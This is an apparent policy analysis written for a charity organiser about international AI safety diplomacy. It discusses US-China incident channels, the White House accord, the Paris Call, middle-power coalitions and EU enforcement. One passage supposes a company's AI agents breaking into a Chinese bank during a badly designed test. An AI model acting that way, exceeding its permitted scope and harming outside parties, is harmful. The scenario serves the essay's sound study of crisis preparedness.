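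President Trump has spoken both for and against regulation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November, at the Shenzhen summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same week in which he said that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted regulations. He may be willing to make rules with Xi but not to accept them from a larger group, so an organiser who writes to the White House should probably avoid the word "global".

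At home, the administration prefers promises that companies make directly to the president. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court could enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it morally binding.

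Four of the six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) are missing from the Paris Call's lists. They accepted the idea of outside auditors when their own country's president asked, so their absence doesn't prove that they oppose outside checks.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, is the American official most relevant to an organiser. He leads the administration's relations with China and joined the Paris meeting, by video according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. His participation did not commit his government to anything, but it meant that a senior American official heard the discussion. There is no public sign that the administration tried to stop its companies from signing.

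### What China signs and where it prefers to talk

China signed the main declarations at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but not the one in Seoul. It joined the first text on military AI but not the next two. All of these texts were non-binding, so China's choices must also have depended on the wording, the host and US-China relations at the time.

The Chinese government has long said that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. This suits China's interests because it has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly, but many poorer countries want the same thing because the UN gives them a seat. China has also founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai. When the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed groupings and to dividing countries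 along ideological lines, VOA reported.

China could still join either of the leaders' declarations, but a Chinese diplomat could complain that American companies signed the Paris text while nobody from China was on either list. The companies' involvement needn't be an obstacle in itself, since China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports a role for companies and research institutes. The charity could therefore ask Chinese researchers and developers to comment on its draft.

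### From Manhattan to Shenzhen

The two governments have also been talking directly. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to begin by defining basic terms, such as "frontier AI model".

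On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later. At the end of the visit, the White House announced a bilateral communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both but called the subject "artificial intelligence" rather than "super intelligence".

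The White House gave no starting date. It also didn't explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out in September.

These gaps would matter in a crisis. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese bank during a badly designed test. American officials would have a few hours to decide whether the break-in counted as an incident, how much to reveal about the model, and how to convince Beijing that American intelligence was not behind it. If the two governments had not settled these points beforehand, they would spend part of their first call arguing about what the channel was for. In *Before the first AI crisis*, from the American Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis happens.

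The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to Reuters' sources. Bessent said the two sides would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, VOA reported.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

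Bessent reported the most specific result in an interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes it. A commander could also satisfy the wording by approving a machine's recommendation within seconds, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

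Bessent's reported remarks did not cover the incident channel, and there is no public report that it has started working since.

Military talks between the two countries have progressed further. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group discussed unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai two weeks later, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Each group has a defined subject and officials whose job is to attend. The AI channel could copy this arrangement, or AI could be added to the crisis group's agenda. Trump and Xi have another chance to agree on this in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

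### Build a coalition first and let it grow

One school of thought would start without the United States and China. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, spreads among states. Campaigners first persuade a few governments one at a time. After a tipping point, other governments adopt the norm quickly, often because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. Eventually people follow it by habit and stop debating it.

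Finnemore and Sikkink found that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states, or 65 UN members, have adopted the norm. Only 21 have endorsed either of the two leaders' declarations, so the coalition would need another 44. Support for a landmine ban reached about 60 states in May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December.

The theory's second condition, which campaigners quote less often, is that the norm must win over critical states, meaning states without which it can't achieve its purpose. For frontier AI, the obvious candidates are the United States and China. The nuclear ban treaty has passed the one-third mark with no nuclear-armed members, so a norm can spread widely without reaching the countries it was meant for.

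A better argument for starting with a coalition is that the United States could join a finished agreement after a change of government. Other countries drafted the Christchurch Call and the 2018 Paris Call, and the United States joined each only after a new president took office. Trump has about two years left. Some of his opponents want much more than the Paris Call offers. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. One member of Congress is weak evidence of future policy, but the administration that takes office in 2029 could differ from Trump's as much as his differs from Biden's.

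Coalition members can also talk to both powers. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, reports that Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance days after signing the American-led San Francisco Declaration. Kazakhstan, which signed the September Call, belongs to both the American and Chinese groupings. A Kazakh diplomat could tell the charity which wording each side would reject.

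The case for an agreement without the United States and China would look weak if 65 countries had joined and no frontier developer had changed how it tests a model as a result. It would also look weaker if an American administration that cared about AI safety ignored the coalition's text and negotiated only with China.

### Are middle powers the wrong place to look?

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher associated with the Carnegie Endowment, criticizes safety strategies that rely on middle powers. He thinks these countries have too little leverage over frontier development to restrain it, and that they should worry first about their own access to the technology and their place in its supply chain.

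Events in 2026 partly support him. When the American government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June, France could only complain and ask for cooperation. A country whose hospitals use American models will hesitate to regulate the companies that develop them. An organiser's time is also limited, and recruiting Marenia for a month would take time away from work on American legislation that would cover Google and OpenAI directly.

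Supporters of middle-power coalitions reply that these countries control parts of the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korea dominates advanced memory. Together, the three countries could in theory attach safety conditions to what they sell.

In practice, this leverage has mostly served the United States. The Netherlands restricted ASML's exports to China after years of American pressure. It is hard to imagine the Dutch government cutting off American companies over a testing rule. South Korea is not on the official lists for either leaders' declaration. The Dutch government lists Japan as a signatory of the Paris Call, but the Japanese government said on 10 November that it was still considering its response.

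A more convincing reply is that much of AI safety diplomacy is possible even though middle powers can't stop a frontier developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased American models without any legal power to demand them, because the companies valued its expertise. A few countries can also agree on a common form for incident reports and find out which of its questions engineers can't answer. Washington and Beijing could then adopt a form that already works if they later want one.

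Leicht is probably right about plans in which middle powers force the leading companies to stop, but his critique is weaker against plans for testing and reporting. He would have to reconsider his larger point if a leading American developer delayed or changed a model because Dutch, Japanese or Korean authorities required it.

### Settle with the two powers first

American officials and developers often argue that if they slow down, Chinese companies will catch up. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Norway and Finland can't remove that worry, because only China can promise restraint by Chinese developers. The United States and China will each want to see the other's promise before making its own.

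Two governments also have fewer sentences to agree on than twenty, and each can control its own companies. The June order took effect on the day Anthropic received it. The talks may be useful even without an agreement. Former American officials argued in July that they would show Washington something of Beijing's progress and weaknesses, as Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports. (Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the Americans.)

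Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1967 they presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has since joined it. But the hotline came only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two close to war, and other countries insisted on adding help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks before they accepted the treaty.

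The main weakness of this position is that it has produced little so far. The incident channel has no public definition of an incident, and the military understanding rests on one official's interview. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened controls on China's remote access to advanced chips. Mint reported that the Treasury, which also leads the AI talks, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

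The talks also depend heavily on two men. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times, but Trump's term ends in January 2029. A deal between the two countries might also protect them from each other and do nothing for Marenia, whose officials would have no part in deciding what counted as serious.

September 2027, a year after the announcement, would be a fair date for judging this approach. If the channel still had no agreed definition of an incident by then, putting the two powers first would have achieved less than the testing institutes do with a joint exercise. A serious cross-border incident in which neither government used the channel would be stronger evidence against the approach.

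An organiser can build a coalition and still help the two powers. The charity's network will need a definition of a serious incident, a reporting form and a list of contacts. American and Chinese experts could discuss all of these in Track 2 talks. Officials in both capitals might find it easier to adopt a form that Ireland and Singapore already use than one the other side wrote.

### Bind developers through their customers

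The third approach doesn't need either power's consent. A developer that wants to sell in a country has to obey that country's law, wherever it is based. The European Union's AI Act already requires the developers of the most powerful models on the EU market to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has shown that companies often apply European rules everywhere because making separate versions costs more. She calls this the Brussels effect.

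How much countries can demand of a company depends on what it would lose by leaving their market. A developer that earned $60 billion a year, a fifth of it in countries that share a testing rule, would lose $12 billion a year by leaving those countries.

| Rule | Yearly cost of obeying | Yearly sales lost by leaving | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before release | $0.3 billion | $12 billion | Obey |
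| A long delay before any release worldwide | $20 billion | $12 billion | Leave |

The figures are invented, and a real company would count profits, not just sales, but the difference in scale is plausible. Customers' governments can probably get a developer to pay for tests, but they can't easily make it hold back its best model everywhere. If more countries had the same rule, a developer would lose more sales by leaving their markets, so a coalition would still help this approach.

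Meta already withheld new models from the EU in 2024 because it considered the rules unpredictable. Chinese developers often publish models that anyone can download, so regulators have no sale to block. A rule about products may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, where an agent could still cause damage.

The United States might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The EU could withstand such measures better than Marenia could.

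If developers began selling a tested model in Europe and an untested one elsewhere, the Brussels effect would have failed for AI. If the Commission stopped enforcing the rules under threat of tariffs, the approach would look doubtful, since no other group of countries has both as large a market and as detailed a law.

An agreement without the two powers is therefore worth having if it covers things its members can do or buy themselves, such as testing, incident reports and conditions in public contracts. It is a poor way to ban a dangerous capability or slow development, which would need at least one of the two powers and probably both. The charity's text keeps to things members can do or buy themselves, but its scientists wanted to add a limit on model capabilities, which would have needed one or both powers.

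### What is a company's promise worth without its government?

Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, although the American government did not. A company can make such a promise freely, but it has to obey American law if the two conflict.

| Promise in Paris | What Washington could do | What would be left |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose capabilities and known risks | Restrict technical details on security grounds | General reports on risk |
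| Support outside evaluation | Bar foreign evaluators from the model, as it barred foreign customers in June | Tests by American evaluators |
| Build shutdown mechanisms | Probably nothing, as it has little reason to object | All of it |
| Warn others of serious incidents | Forbid the release of sensitive details | Warnings with little detail, or late ones |

The Paris wording makes such a conflict less likely. Signatories promise to follow safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities", according to the Dutch government's copy. For Anthropic's work in California, those authorities are American. The qualifications on shutdowns and outside evaluation also give companies leeway. A company could therefore obey an American order and argue that it had kept its word. This protects the company but makes the text less useful to Marenia.

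BetaKit noted after the signing that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, but it is part of a government that declined to sign. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a company can be liable for breaking a code of conduct if it advertises that it follows the code and the promise is firm and verifiable. A court would first have to accept that the Paris Call is a code of conduct. If it did, a promise to disclose known risks might qualify, but a promise to support evaluation "where appropriate" probably wouldn't.

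Contracts are a simpler option. Canada, France, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain all buy software, so a health ministry in any of them could copy the Paris promises into its next contract for an AI system and demand its money back if the supplier breaks them. This requires no new treaty or American approval, although an American order could still interrupt the service.

The companies' signatures could make American participation more likely. A developer that already pays for outside testing has a reason to want its rivals to pay too, just as American CFC producers wanted their rivals to bear the same costs in the 1980s. OpenAI and Anthropic could tell Congress that they already meet most of the conditions, and the United States could join without asking much more of them.

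But voluntary promises can also weaken the case for joining. The administration can point to the White House accord and say that American companies already have auditors, so nobody needs a foreign agreement. Earlier cases don't show whether company promises make a government more likely to join. American companies signed both the 2018 Paris Call and the Christchurch Call before their government did, but the Biden administration might have joined even if they hadn't.

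The accord's six companies have promised to use outside auditors, and the Paris signatories have promised a public repository of evaluation results. In the meantime, the charity could make a modest request by asking Bessent to let those auditors send their non-sensitive findings to the repository. He could agree without signing the Paris Call, and Google's and Meta's results would then reach governments that have no other way to get them.
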